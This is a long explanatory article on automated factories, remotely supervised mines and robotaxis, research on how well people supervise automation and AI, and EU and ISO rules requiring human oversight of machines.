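Some small shops are exceptions. John Hill, the owner of Midwest Mold Services, which makes metal moulds for plastic parts, told Michigan Public that its machines keep running in an empty building after the operators go home. Moulds are usually one-off products, but carving one out of steel can take many hours, so a single setup may last all night. How long a cell can run unattended depends on how often a person has to step in, and a varied product with long cycles may require this less often than a uniform one with short cycles.

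The first workers are usually the cheapest to replace. Markoff reports a consultant's example in which a $250,000 robotic system replaces two operators who earn $50,000 each, so the saved wages alone cover its price in two and a half years. The last worker can still be worth keeping. Having one technician on duty around the clock takes about 4.2 full-time employees, which costs $210,000 a year at the same wage. If the technician looks after 20 machines, that is about $1.20 per machine per hour. If an hour of a machine's time is worth $50, the technician covers that cost by preventing stoppages that would take up 2.4% of the time.

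The calculation may also explain why the most automated plants don't run unattended the longest. Xiaomi loses 600 phones an hour when one of its lines stops, so it makes sense to keep technicians nearby. The owner of a lathe in Minnesota that stops at two in the morning loses only a few parts and can wait until morning to fix it.

Capability still limits some of the work. Tesla was willing to pay for a robot to place the mats but couldn't get one that did it well enough. None of these plants had machines that carried out the varied repairs, or that decided the layout was wrong and redesigned it. For other tasks, capability and cost are hard to separate, because engineers could build a special machine for almost any single chore, but few companies would pay for one that works four times a year.

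Once a plant needs one person, there is also less reason to automate the jobs that person can do between other tasks. Mazak left its second lathe to a human operator partly because somebody had to be in the area anyway, Simkin explained.

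## Plants, mines and vehicle fleets supervised from a distance

The last person needed to supervise an automated plant can work outside the building. Shenyang Machine Tool's night inspector watches screens in the next room, but could do so from much further away. Rio Tinto supervises driverless trains from a city 1,500 kilometres from its mines, and people in the Philippines advise driverless taxis in California. People are on duty at all hours for both the trains and the taxis.

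### Two valves in Yokkaichi

Chemical plants were among the first to move their operators into control rooms. Their products flow continuously, and most of the control is already automatic. A standard controller compares a reading, such as a liquid level, with its target and adjusts a valve to reduce the difference. More elaborate ones use a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond. Operators take over when neither type works well enough.

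At a plant in Yokkaichi, Japan, neither type could manage a distillation column that purifies butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. The level in the column had to stay steady while waste heat replaced as much steam as possible, and rain or snow could upset the balance by suddenly changing the temperature. Operators adjusted two valves about every 15 minutes, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*.

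In early 2022 a reinforcement-learning controller from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, took over two valves on one column of a chemical plant for 35 days. Conventional control continued elsewhere in the plant, so Yokogawa (2022) overstated the result when it announced that AI had autonomously run a chemical plant. The result is still impressive, because operators working at their usual pace would have made about 3,360 rounds of adjustments in that time. The operators never took over manually, and all of the product met its specification.

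The controller first learned on a simulator of the plant, and engineers compared its choices with past and live data. For the next six months it only recommended settings, and operators typed in the ones they accepted. It then had direct control, within fixed limits.

Operators still monitored the column and could switch off the AI at any time and set the valves themselves. The plant also kept its alarms and interlocks. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," said Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials, which now runs the plant. In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a member of the production team recalls that operators phoned several times during the 35 days to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

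ENEOS Materials formally adopted the controller in March 2023. Yokogawa (2023) reports that it cut the steam used to maintain the liquid level by 40% compared with manual control, and that the same AI model could stay in use after engineers modified the plant during a maintenance shutdown. The production team, however, mentions an improved version that started in April 2022, after a shutdown. Both accounts can be true if the old version still worked, but people were still improving the controller.

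By 2026 the controller had been in routine use for more than four years without model-related problems, according to a Control Global article sponsored by Yokogawa. In October 2025, Yokogawa announced that several coordinated AI controllers were running a larger process, the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia (Yokogawa, 2025). Early results showed that the process used 10 to 15% less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the gases) and about 5% less electricity, with far fewer manual interventions. The companies were still evaluating the system and didn't say how many operators remained.

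### Cooling Google's data centres

DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, also started with a system that recommended settings, in this case for the pumps, chillers and cooling towers of a data centre. The best settings depend on the weather and on how hard the computers are working. Operators decided whether to apply the recommendations. In 2016 DeepMind reported that neural networks had cut the energy used for cooling by 40% in a test at a working data centre.

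The operators said that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In 2018 DeepMind described a new version that controlled the cooling directly, repeating the same cycle every five minutes:

1. The system collects readings from thousands of sensors.
2. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use.
3. The system discards combinations that break the operators' safety limits or whose effects are too uncertain, then picks the one that should use the least energy.
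4. The data centre's own control system checks the choice against its limits before applying it.

Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the local system would then go back to its ordinary rules. The energy savings began at 12% and reached about 30% after nine months. They stayed below 40% partly because DeepMind kept the system within a narrower range of settings, giving up some savings for safety.

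Savings elsewhere have been smaller. In a 2022 paper, DeepMind and its partners reported savings of about 9% and 13% in live trials at two commercial sites. By 2025 Phaidra was selling AI control of cooling to other operators. Its co-founder Jim Gao had led DeepMind's work on data centres.

When the AI stops in one of Google's data centres, a conventional automatic controller takes over. It wastes some energy but gives people time to find out what went wrong. In Yokkaichi, operators have to go back to adjusting the two valves themselves. Both systems show that software can make a decision every few minutes for months without anyone approving each one. They don't show that a plant can do without operators, since people still handled equipment faults and could overrule the AI.

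### Trucks and trains run from Perth

Remote control of a mine is harder because trucks can hit things. The mining company Rio Tinto supervises its iron-ore mines in the Pilbara region of Western Australia from an operations centre in Perth with about 400 staff. In December 2017 the company said that about a fifth of its nearly 400 haul trucks in the region were driverless. It planned to have more than 130 driverless trucks there by the end of 2019.

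Central software assigns each truck a destination. The truck follows a GPS route, accounts for the position and speed of other vehicles, and stops if something is in the way. Controllers supervise the traffic and handle exceptions. At the mine, people still operate the diggers that fill the trucks, and technicians go out to a truck that can't continue. Rio Tinto estimated that in 2016 each driverless truck worked about 700 hours more than one with a driver, or nearly two hours a day. That is roughly the time a driver would lose to breaks and shift changes.

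The company started running driverless ore trains in 2018. The trains are about 2.4 kilometres long and run on a network of about 1,700 kilometres that connects 16 mines with the ports. Controllers in Perth set the routes, while onboard equipment controls the speed and brakes. Cameras on the locomotives and at public level crossings let staff see the line.

In May 2024 one of these trains ran into broken-down wagons on the track. Three locomotives and about twenty wagons derailed, but nobody was hurt. A loaded train of that size needs more than a kilometre to stop, so watching the camera more closely would probably not have prevented the collision. A person or the signalling system has to detect the wagons before the train comes within that distance.

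A supervision ratio is hard to work out from these figures because the 400 people in Perth also coordinate processing plants, ports and power supply. The company's Pilbara operations employ many thousands more. Remote control has moved some jobs to the city and removed most of the driving from the trucks and trains involved, but many people still work at the mines.

### Two kilometres from the mill

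Staff at Ansteel, a Chinese steelmaker, control its Guanbaoshan ore-processing plant from a centre two kilometres away. Xinhua reporters who visited in 2026 saw two large ball mills (rotating drums that grind ore) running while robots inspected and cleaned the plant. The control system directs the machinery that turns raw ore into finished product, and people at the centre can control every stage.

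The robots are more interesting than the distance because they do inspection and cleaning, two of the jobs that usually bring people onto the floor of an automated plant. But Xinhua doesn't report how many people work in the control centre, how often they step in, or who repairs a mill when it breaks. A technician could drive over in a few minutes, so the plant gets people away from noise and dust without long waits for repairs.

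### How a driverless taxi asks for help

Waymo, the driverless-taxi company owned by Alphabet, has published more about its human helpers than the mines have, mostly in a February 2026 letter to Senator Edward Markey. When a car encounters an ambiguous situation, such as an obstacle that may block the lane, it sends a request to a shared pool of remote assistants. Software matches the request with an available assistant who has the right training. The assistant answers a question or suggests a path, which the car can use or reject, and then returns to the pool.

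This usually takes seconds. The car keeps assessing the scene while it waits, and Waymo reports that the car resolves the vast majority of requests before anyone answers. Other requests have little to do with driving, such as checking whether a passenger has left the car dirty. A senior team based in the United States handles collisions, the police and towing.

Nobody watches a particular car, so the assistants can't notice a problem that the car's own system fails to detect. This means they are not quite on the loop in the usual sense, unlike people in the control room in Perth or Yokkaichi, who can look at the readings and step in unasked.

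### Why helpers advise and don't drive

Remote staff advise the car rather than steer it partly because the connection is delayed. Waymo puts the median delay at about 150 milliseconds each way for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. At 30 miles an hour, a car covers nearly seven metres in the half-second a signal takes to reach the Philippines and return, and human reaction time would add to that, so a remote driver would be steering from an old picture. Advice such as "pass the lorry on the left" is still useful half a second later, and the car can brake for a cyclist in the meantime.

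Advising a car also takes much less of a person's time than driving it remotely. A remote driver has to stay with one car, while an assistant can help dozens in an hour. If the connection fails, the car can look for a place to pull over.

Companies differ on whether remote staff may drive their vehicles. Aurora, which runs driverless lorries, doesn't allow remote driving, and its vehicles are designed to pull off the road safely if nobody answers. Tesla lets its operators, as a last resort, take over a car that is stationary or barely moving and drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. Waymo has a tool that can move a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles an hour, but as of February 2026 had used it only in training.

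A car that can reject a remote assistant's advice may still follow bad advice. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out, after a remote assistant had given the car wrong information. The car had requested help with a situation its software couldn't assess, and in such situations it is also least able to detect a wrong answer.

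### About 43 cars per helper

Waymo disclosed in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 assistants are on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about 43 vehicles per assistant. The true ratio is probably lower, because there are always some cars charging or parked. Waymo treats its ratio as confidential, and all seven companies that Markey questioned refused to disclose how often people help their cars.

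The published figures put an upper bound on how much help Waymo's cars get from remote assistants. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock work 11,760 hours a week, and Waymo provides about 400,000 rides a week. Even if every assistant were always busy, that would be less than two minutes of help per ride. The cars must therefore do nearly all the driving themselves, contrary to the common suspicion that people are steering them remotely.

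But the 70 don't include the people who clean, charge and repair the cars, talk to passengers or collect vehicles from the roadside. Losing the remote assistants would leave a driverless taxi company with some stranded cars, but losing the depot staff would soon shut down its service.

### The power cut of December 2025

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But sometimes a car sent a request to a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go, and waited for the answer. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that this precaution dated from the company's early deployment, when the fleet was smaller.

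Two filings with California's utilities regulator, Waymo (2026) and SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), make it possible to reconstruct the day:

- Around noon, the first signals failed. Waymo's cars had no notable trouble with them for several hours.
- At 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the substation found a Waymo car blocking traffic and had to move it.
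- At about 3 p.m., Waymo began calling cars back because its own buildings were losing power.
- At about 5 p.m., requests for confirmation rose well above normal. Answers slowed down, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for them.
- At 5:14 p.m., an ambulance set out and met a disabled Waymo car on the way. It arrived 40 minutes late.
- At 5:55 p.m., Waymo suspended the service. The city received most of its reports of stuck cars between 6 and 8 p.m.

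Over the afternoon and evening, 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted as needing outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and the county transportation authority, SFCTA, both reported these stops as about 1,500 stalled robotaxis, which is more than the number of cars in the area. Waymo also points out that some of the stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion.

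More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, but somebody had to collect the remaining 60 or so cars. Even a car that eventually drives on can block an ambulance for a long time. Compared with six incidents involving driverless cars on the previous Saturday, the city recorded 42 between 2 p.m. and midnight. Seven of these 42 involved blocked public transport vehicles, one of which was 41 minutes late. The city believes that the true numbers were higher, because its staff were too busy with more urgent work to report every incident.

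Waymo's emergency telephone line was overloaded too. Dispatchers called it 31 times, and one spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. The dispatchers were already handling about 40% more emergency calls than on an average day. The power cut had overloaded the assistants, the people answering Waymo's telephone, and the city staff who might have moved the cars.

### When every machine calls at once

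Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving car safety, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a software failure in the cars. Stopping to request guidance was a sensible rule for a single car at a broken signal, but it failed because hundreds of cars followed it on the same evening.

An example with invented request rates shows how quickly this can happen. If each of 3,000 cars asks for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, the requests keep 25 assistants busy on average, and a pool of 70 is mostly idle. If 800 of those cars instead reach a dark traffic signal every five minutes and ask for help each time, the fleet needs about 98 assistants. The pool is then 28 people short, though only just over a quarter of the cars have changed their behaviour.

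The formula for the supervision ratio uses the average rate of calls, and a yearly average doesn't show an evening like this. Waiting cars also lengthen the queue, because they cause congestion that confuses other cars and delays the crews coming to collect them. Bryant Walker Smith, writing for Stanford CIS, noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so someone might have had to free them in a particular order. An assistant who handles one request at a time, from whichever car comes next, may not see that the order matters.

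More remote assistants would help in an emergency. In *Waymo's San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (Cyprus Mail, 2026), Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, says the government should make sure companies have backup remote operations for catastrophic failures. Waymo told the city that it can add assistants when demand rises, but it wouldn't say how many. Keeping people on standby for rare emergencies is expensive, and they would have to be ready within minutes.

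Preventing requests takes less work than answering them. Since the power cut, Waymo has set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dead signals, and it can now mark a whole region as having a blackout. Cars there get the information they need without asking, so one decision replaces hundreds about single intersections. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, makes fewer cars available when its helpers are overloaded.

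A fix for blackouts doesn't prevent other events from stopping many cars at once, though. Holiday traffic stranded Waymo cars on 4 July 2026 (Clark, 2026, *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*). On 18 November the company paused its San Francisco service after several cars got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The cars also share their software, and therefore its faults. That same month, Waymo recalled its robotaxis because they had trouble with closed freeway lanes and with intersections where people direct the traffic. The remedy is a software update (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*), so the shared software also makes it easier to correct every car.

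Factories have the same problem, but it is less serious because a stopped lathe doesn't block an ambulance. When one person looks after 60 machines that each need attention once a shift, at random times, a stopped machine is down for about 19 minutes, as calculated earlier. If a dip in the power supply stops all 60 at once, restarting them at six minutes each takes that person six hours, and the average machine is down for about three hours. A single command to restart every machine would save most of that time. But if the supervisor gave it before the power was stable, or while a part was loose in one of the lathes, the mistake would also reach all 60 machines.

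## How well people supervise machines, and where the law requires them to

The robot trials and the case reports of AI managers show that machines still need correcting. Psychologists have studied since the 1940s whether people notice such errors in time and correct them properly. The law may also require a supervisor, whether or not the supervision is effective.

### The ironies of automation

The best-known argument that people make poor supervisors takes up five pages. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, was writing mainly about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft. The argument goes roughly like this:

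1. A designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible. Operators keep the tasks that the designer couldn't work out how to automate, which are an arbitrary collection and often the hardest ones.
2. Operators lose their skill at running the plant by hand. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner makes it swing around the target. After a long spell of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like a beginner.
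3. Operators also know less about what the plant is doing at any moment. Those who ran a process by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before a shift to get a feel for it. Somebody who responds to an alarm doesn't have that time.
4. Faults are rare, and even a highly motivated person can't watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if almost nothing happens on it.
5. When operators do have to take over, something has usually gone wrong already. They then need more skill than usual, and they have less.

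Bainbridge adds that companies install a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then ask the operator to check those decisions. If the computer weighs more factors than a person can, and does it faster, the operator can't check each step and can only judge whether the result looks acceptable. Making operators write down readings doesn't keep them alert, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

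Bainbridge calls it perhaps the final irony that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to intervene, may need the most spending on training. The first supervisors had run their plants by hand and could rely on that experience, but their successors would not have it.

### Watching for rare faults

The half-hour limit comes from experiments by the psychologist Norman Mackworth, who wanted to know why radar operators missed submarines during the Second World War. For two hours, people watched a pointer move in small steps around a blank clock face and pressed a key whenever it made a double step. They missed about 15% of the double steps in the first half hour and just over a quarter in each later half hour.

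In Mackworth's experiments, the watchers' attention dropped early and then levelled off, and they still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end. People who alternated half an hour of watching with half an hour of rest didn't get worse. Judging by these results, Bainbridge goes too far in calling monitoring for rare faults "humanly impossible".

A machine that usually works is also hard to supervise because people come to trust it. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested this in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*. Their 24 participants steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. They also had to catch any faults the system missed. They caught about 33% of these when the system's reliability stayed constant and about 82% when it kept changing.

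If factory workers caught errors at those rates, one who caught a third would miss about five of the roughly eight failures in a shift of Xiaomi's nut-loading robots, while one who caught 82% would miss one or two.

In a second experiment, participants had only the engine system to watch, and they caught nearly all of its misses. People therefore neglected the automation mostly when they had something else to do. This creates a dilemma for plant managers, because the cheapest way to employ a supervisor is to give that person other work between alarms, and that work draws attention away from the machine.

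### Taking over after a failure

*Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) combined 18 experiments on what happens when automation fails. More automation improved routine performance and reduced people's workload, but it made them worse at coping with failures, especially when the system chose the action instead of only presenting information. This supports Bainbridge's main point, though most of the experiments used short laboratory tasks that participants had only just learned.

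Driving studies give the clearest measurements of how long people need to take over from a machine. In a meta-analysis of 129 studies, Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019) found that drivers took an average of about 2.7 seconds to respond when an automated car asked them to take over. A car at 110 kilometres an hour covers about 80 metres in that time. Merat, Jamson and colleagues (2014) found in a simulator that drivers needed much longer, 35 to 40 seconds, to steer steadily again. A car at the same speed travels more than a kilometre in that time.

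The evidence on lost skill is more mixed than Bainbridge's argument suggests. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with various parts of the automation switched off. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly still good, even if they seldom practised it. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising a failed instrument. This suggests that factory operators who can still work the controls by hand may have forgotten how to decide which ones to use.

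More recently, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) found what looks like a loss of skill within months. They studied colonoscopies at four Polish centres where doctors had begun using an AI system that points out possible growths. In procedures done without AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the system arrived to 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, and the patients or the doctors' workload may have changed between the two periods. Still, the doctors were experienced, so the result is a reason to worry about operators who take over only when a system is down.

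### When people overrule an algorithm

People in warehouses, shops and planning offices often supervise software by changing its recommendations. Researchers can compare these changes with what happened next, and such comparisons provide some of the best evidence on supervision outside the laboratory.

At a warehouse of the Chinese company Alibaba, an algorithm recommended a box for each order. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found that workers used a different box for 5.8% of packages, which increased packing time. Workers often had a reason, such as the algorithm lacking information about an item or the items fitting the box only in an arrangement that was hard to find. The researchers changed the algorithm to predict which recommendations workers would reject and to recommend a larger box from the start in those cases. In a field experiment, workers then switched boxes for 23.8% of the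 targeted packages, down from 29.5%, and packed them 4.5% faster.

Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues (2010) studied five supermarkets where software recommended how much to order each day. The managers regularly moved orders from busy days to quiet ones because they had to find staff to shelve the goods, and the software didn't account for that cost. Their changes improved on the software's recommendations. The researchers then wrote a method that learned from those changes and spread the work more evenly than the managers had, with a similar amount of stock.

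Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) ran a field experiment at a car parts retailer and found that letting merchants overrule a stocking tool reduced profitability by nearly 6%. The merchants' changes raised profitability for products whose sales were still growing, probably because the tool had little past data to use, but lowered it for mature and declining products.

Factories plan production from sales forecasts, which planners often adjust too. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009) collected more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. At three of them, the adjustments improved accuracy on average. Large adjustments tended to help, and small ones often did harm. Planners usually need a reason to make a large change, such as a promotion or a lost customer, but they may make a small one only because they feel obliged to do something. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward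 ones, which suggests that some planners were optimistic.

People seem to improve on software mainly when they have information it lacks. This advantage may not last, because once somebody notices that shelf-stacking costs matter, a programmer can add them to the software.

### Why a better machine is harder to correct

A supervisor can catch a machine's errors and can also spoil its correct work. If the machine is wrong in a share e of cases, and the person corrects a share c of the errors but changes a share w of the right answers to wrong ones, the final error rate is:

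e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

Suppose a person corrects half of a machine's errors but changes 1% of its right answers to wrong ones. This would cut a 10% error rate to 5.9%, but raise a 1% error rate to about 1.5%. The person would have to spoil fewer than about one right answer in 200 to improve on the more accurate machine.

In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination beat both where people were better than the AI, but where the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse by about half a standard deviation. The losses came in decision-making tasks. In tasks that involved creating something, such as a text, the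 combination did slightly better on average than the better of the two alone, but there were too few of these experiments to be sure.

The AI in those experiments is now old. Better models should make a person's corrections less useful in any task where the person has no extra information, and an early sign of this came soon afterwards. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Those who could consult GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those using ordinary reference sources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors had the right answer available but often didn't use it. But written cases leave out examining the patient, when a doctor may learn things that the model can't.

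Better software can also make people try less hard. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 recruiters judge job applications with help from AI. Those given higher-quality AI put in less effort and judged less accurately than those given lower-quality AI.

People and AI can work well together if the work is divided sensibly. In a Swedish breast-screening trial with more than 100,000 women, an AI system rated the risk in each scan in one group. One radiologist read the low-risk scans and two read the high-risk ones. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every scan. Radiologists in the AI group detected 29% more cancers with 44% fewer readings. No group used AI alone, so we can't tell how much the radiologists added. Dividing the work this way does spare radiologists from having to concentrate equally on thousands of images, nearly all of them normal.

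### Making supervision work

Bainbridge's first remedy is to have a machine monitor the process and alert a person when something happens. This works only if the alerts are few enough to read. In the last 11 minutes before an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, in 1994, two operators received 275 alarms, or one every 2.4 seconds. EEMUA, a British association of engineering companies, recommends no more than about one alarm every ten minutes in normal operation. Software that groups alarms by their cause would help operators keep up.

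An alarm can also come too late because the automation has hidden the fault, as when a controller keeps refilling a leaking tank. Bainbridge therefore recommends that automatic systems monitor their own controls for unusual behaviour and that they fail obviously. An alarm on how often the tank's refill valve opens would catch the leak days before an alarm on its level.

Where a plant needs someone to watch for rare faults, managers can add test faults so that the observer sees them more often. Airports add false images of weapons to scans of real bags and tell the screener afterwards. A factory could similarly put a few marked defective parts on an inspection line.

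The second remedy is practice. Bainbridge suggests that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or use a simulator if this isn't practical. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has thought of, so training should teach general strategies as well as set responses. The results from the 747 simulator suggest that operators should spend much of their practice time on diagnosis.

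Supervisors also need the authority to stop the machine, and they need to believe they have it. Operators at the chemical plant in Yokkaichi could switch off the AI at any time, but several times they phoned to ask whether they could. Bainbridge knew of a plant with the opposite problem, where operators switched the process to manual at night unless managers were present. Both groups seem to have been unsure when they should step in, and a written rule agreed beforehand might have settled it.

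None of this helps if there is too little time to act. For a failure that develops within seconds, Bainbridge advises making the response automatic. If that is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, the advice is not to build the process. People can handle failures that leave them several minutes to think. For failures in between, they can sometimes gain time with a few actions they have practised until they need no thought. A lathe that stops safely by itself is an easy case, because the supervisor has all night to work out what happened and only production is lost.

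### What the rules require

Two European Union laws that affect machines include provisions on human supervision. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, sets safety requirements for machines sold or put into use in the EU. The AI Act covers AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Robot makers and the firms that install robots also follow ISO 10218, an international safety standard that had a new edition in 2025.

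| Rule | Start | What a person must be able to do | Constant presence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery Regulation, autonomous mobile machines | 20 January 2027 | Receive alerts, see the machine and its surroundings, and stop it, start it or move it to safety | No |
| Machinery Regulation, fixed machines | 20 January 2027 | Stop the machine, in most cases with an emergency stop | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system | Understand, monitor, overrule and stop the system | No, but somebody must have the job of overseeing it |
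| ISO 10218 | Published in 2025 | Select the operating mode, stop the robot and restart it safely | Only in manual modes |

### Driverless carts and unattended lathes

The Machinery Regulation's strictest supervision rule concerns autonomous mobile machinery, such as a driverless vehicle that carries castings between machines. Where relevant, the manufacturer must give it a "supervisory function", a remote link that lets a person receive information and send a few orders. If the function is off, the machine must not be able to operate.

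The regulation defines supervision as "remote non permanent surveillance", so nobody has to watch the machine all the time. The machine must alert the supervisor to dangerous or unforeseen situations that need a person. The supervisor may only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position, and only while able to see it and its working area, directly or indirectly. The machine must also carry out its safety functions by itself, even when following the supervisor's orders. This arrangement is sensible given the evidence on takeovers, because it doesn't depend on a remote supervisor reacting within two seconds. The regulation doesn't set a response time or limit how many machines one person may supervise, so one person could in principle look after a large fleet.

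A fixed machining cell needs no such link. The regulation requires "unsupervised machinery" to give a warning sound or light if a fault could endanger people. Manufacturers must limit the need for operators to intervene. A machine in automatic mode may restart after a stoppage without anyone pressing a button, as long as this creates no hazard. Corey Greenwald had to send somebody in to press start at his shop in the United States, but the European rule would not in itself have required this.

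Under another provision, designers must avoid "monitoring that requires lengthy concentration", which is consistent with Mackworth's results. The control system of a machine that learns must keep to the defined task and space, and people must be able to correct the machine at all times to keep it safe. This requires a means of correction, but it doesn't require anyone to stand by.

The regulation governs how manufacturers design machines. Member states can add their own rules to protect workers who use the machines, so national law may still require a plant to keep staff on site. The regulation does not cover ordinary road vehicles, including driverless taxis.

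### Article 14 and its postponement

The European Commission's *Article 14*, the current text of the AI Act's rule on human oversight, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to understand a system's abilities and limits, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it safely. They must also stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends.

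The amount of oversight the article requires depends on the risk, the system's autonomy and how a company uses it. A person doesn't have to approve each decision or sit beside the system. The article requires two people to confirm a result only for certain systems that identify people from a distance, for example by their faces. They must do so before anyone acts on the result, though the article allows exceptions.

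Telling people about automation bias is the weakest part of this. In the flight-simulator experiment, people missed failures because they were busy with other tasks, and a warning would not have given them more time. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* argues that the law concentrates on the companies that provide AI systems and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Under the same law, the high-risk requirements no longer apply directly to machinery. The Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that the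 change is meant to reorganise the obligations rather than remove them, but its effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* objects to the change because AI in machines increasingly does the job of mechanical safeguards, and a failure can kill. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's general safety rules will cover such machines from January 2027.

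Much of the AI in a factory will probably fall outside these requirements. The test under the amended law is whether the provider intends the AI to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, so a camera that stops a robot when a worker comes near would be covered. A system meant only for automation, better performance or quality control unrelated to safety is not covered, which normally excludes software that schedules jobs on lathes.

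Article 14 of the EU AI Act will affect AI systems that manage people more than those that run machines. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes recruiting staff, deciding on dismissals and evaluating performance. Mona, the agent that hired baristas for a café in Stockholm, did this kind of work. From December 2027, a company that uses a new agent for such work in the EU will probably have to give a competent person the authority to overrule it. The company could still let the same agent order supplies, even in large quantities, without oversight.

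### Robot cells

ISO 10218 has two parts, one for the robot and one for the complete installation. The second part covers the robot together with its tools, workpieces, program and surrounding equipment, because the same arm can be harmless when handling a box of tissues and dangerous when handling a hot bolt (ISO, 2025). The standard also no longer uses the term "collaborative robot", because whether people can safely share a space with a robot depends on how it is used.

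A robot's operating mode determines what people must do. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* describes a selector that locks in each position, such as a key switch, with separate requirements for automatic mode and for manual modes at reduced and high speed. In a manual mode, a person typically holds a switch that stops the robot when released or squeezed too hard. In automatic mode, the robot runs its program while guards or sensors protect anyone nearby, so a lights-out cell can run all weekend with nobody there and still follow the standard.

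Protective equipment can still make it necessary for a person to come to the cell. If someone steps through a light barrier, the robot stops, and a person usually has to check that the area is clear and reset the system from outside. A falling part can trip the same barrier at night, and the cell may then stand idle until someone arrives, even though nothing is wrong with the robot.

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them, but following one can have legal effect. Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards* quotes an explanation that, under Europe's old machinery law, following the robot safety standard gave a presumption of conformity, meaning that authorities assumed the machine met the legal requirements the standard covered. The United States adopted the new edition as a national standard. ANSI reports that it is 374 pages long, up from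 162. The part on installations doesn't cover the hazards of a robot moving on a mobile platform, so a robot that travels between stations needs further safety rules.

### Legal need and technical need

A person's presence in a plant may therefore be weak evidence of what its machines can do. Even if a driverless cart ran for a year without needing help, EU law would require its supervisory function to be on the whole time. No law requires a person to fill a lathe's bar feeder, but the lathe stops if nobody does. To find out whether machines need people, one has to count the times a supervisor's action changed the result, and leave out the hours spent on duty because a rule required it.

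Legally requiring a human supervisor can make sense even where that person rarely improves the output. Somebody has to be able to stop a machine that threatens to injure people, and the public may refuse to accept a dangerous plant with nobody in charge. Bainbridge gave public acceptance as one reason to expect that people would always have a substantial part in automated systems. That reason could still hold for machines that seldom make mistakes.

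A rule requiring human supervision can give someone a job that people do badly and then hold that person responsible. In March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact, but the software failed to predict her path. The safety operator behind the wheel, who was supposed to step in, had been looking at a phone. US investigators blamed the operator's inattention and also criticised Uber for doing too little about complacency. Uber had earlier cut the number of operators in each car from two to one. Prosecutors decided not to charge the company, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

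## Forecasts of production with no people at all

Forecasts are the only evidence on whether a whole supply chain could run without people. For single factories there are also company plans, which are evidence of what a company intends to pay for. Neither forecasts nor plans can show that machines will be able to do the work, and a forecast is about as reliable as the forecaster's reasoning and track record.

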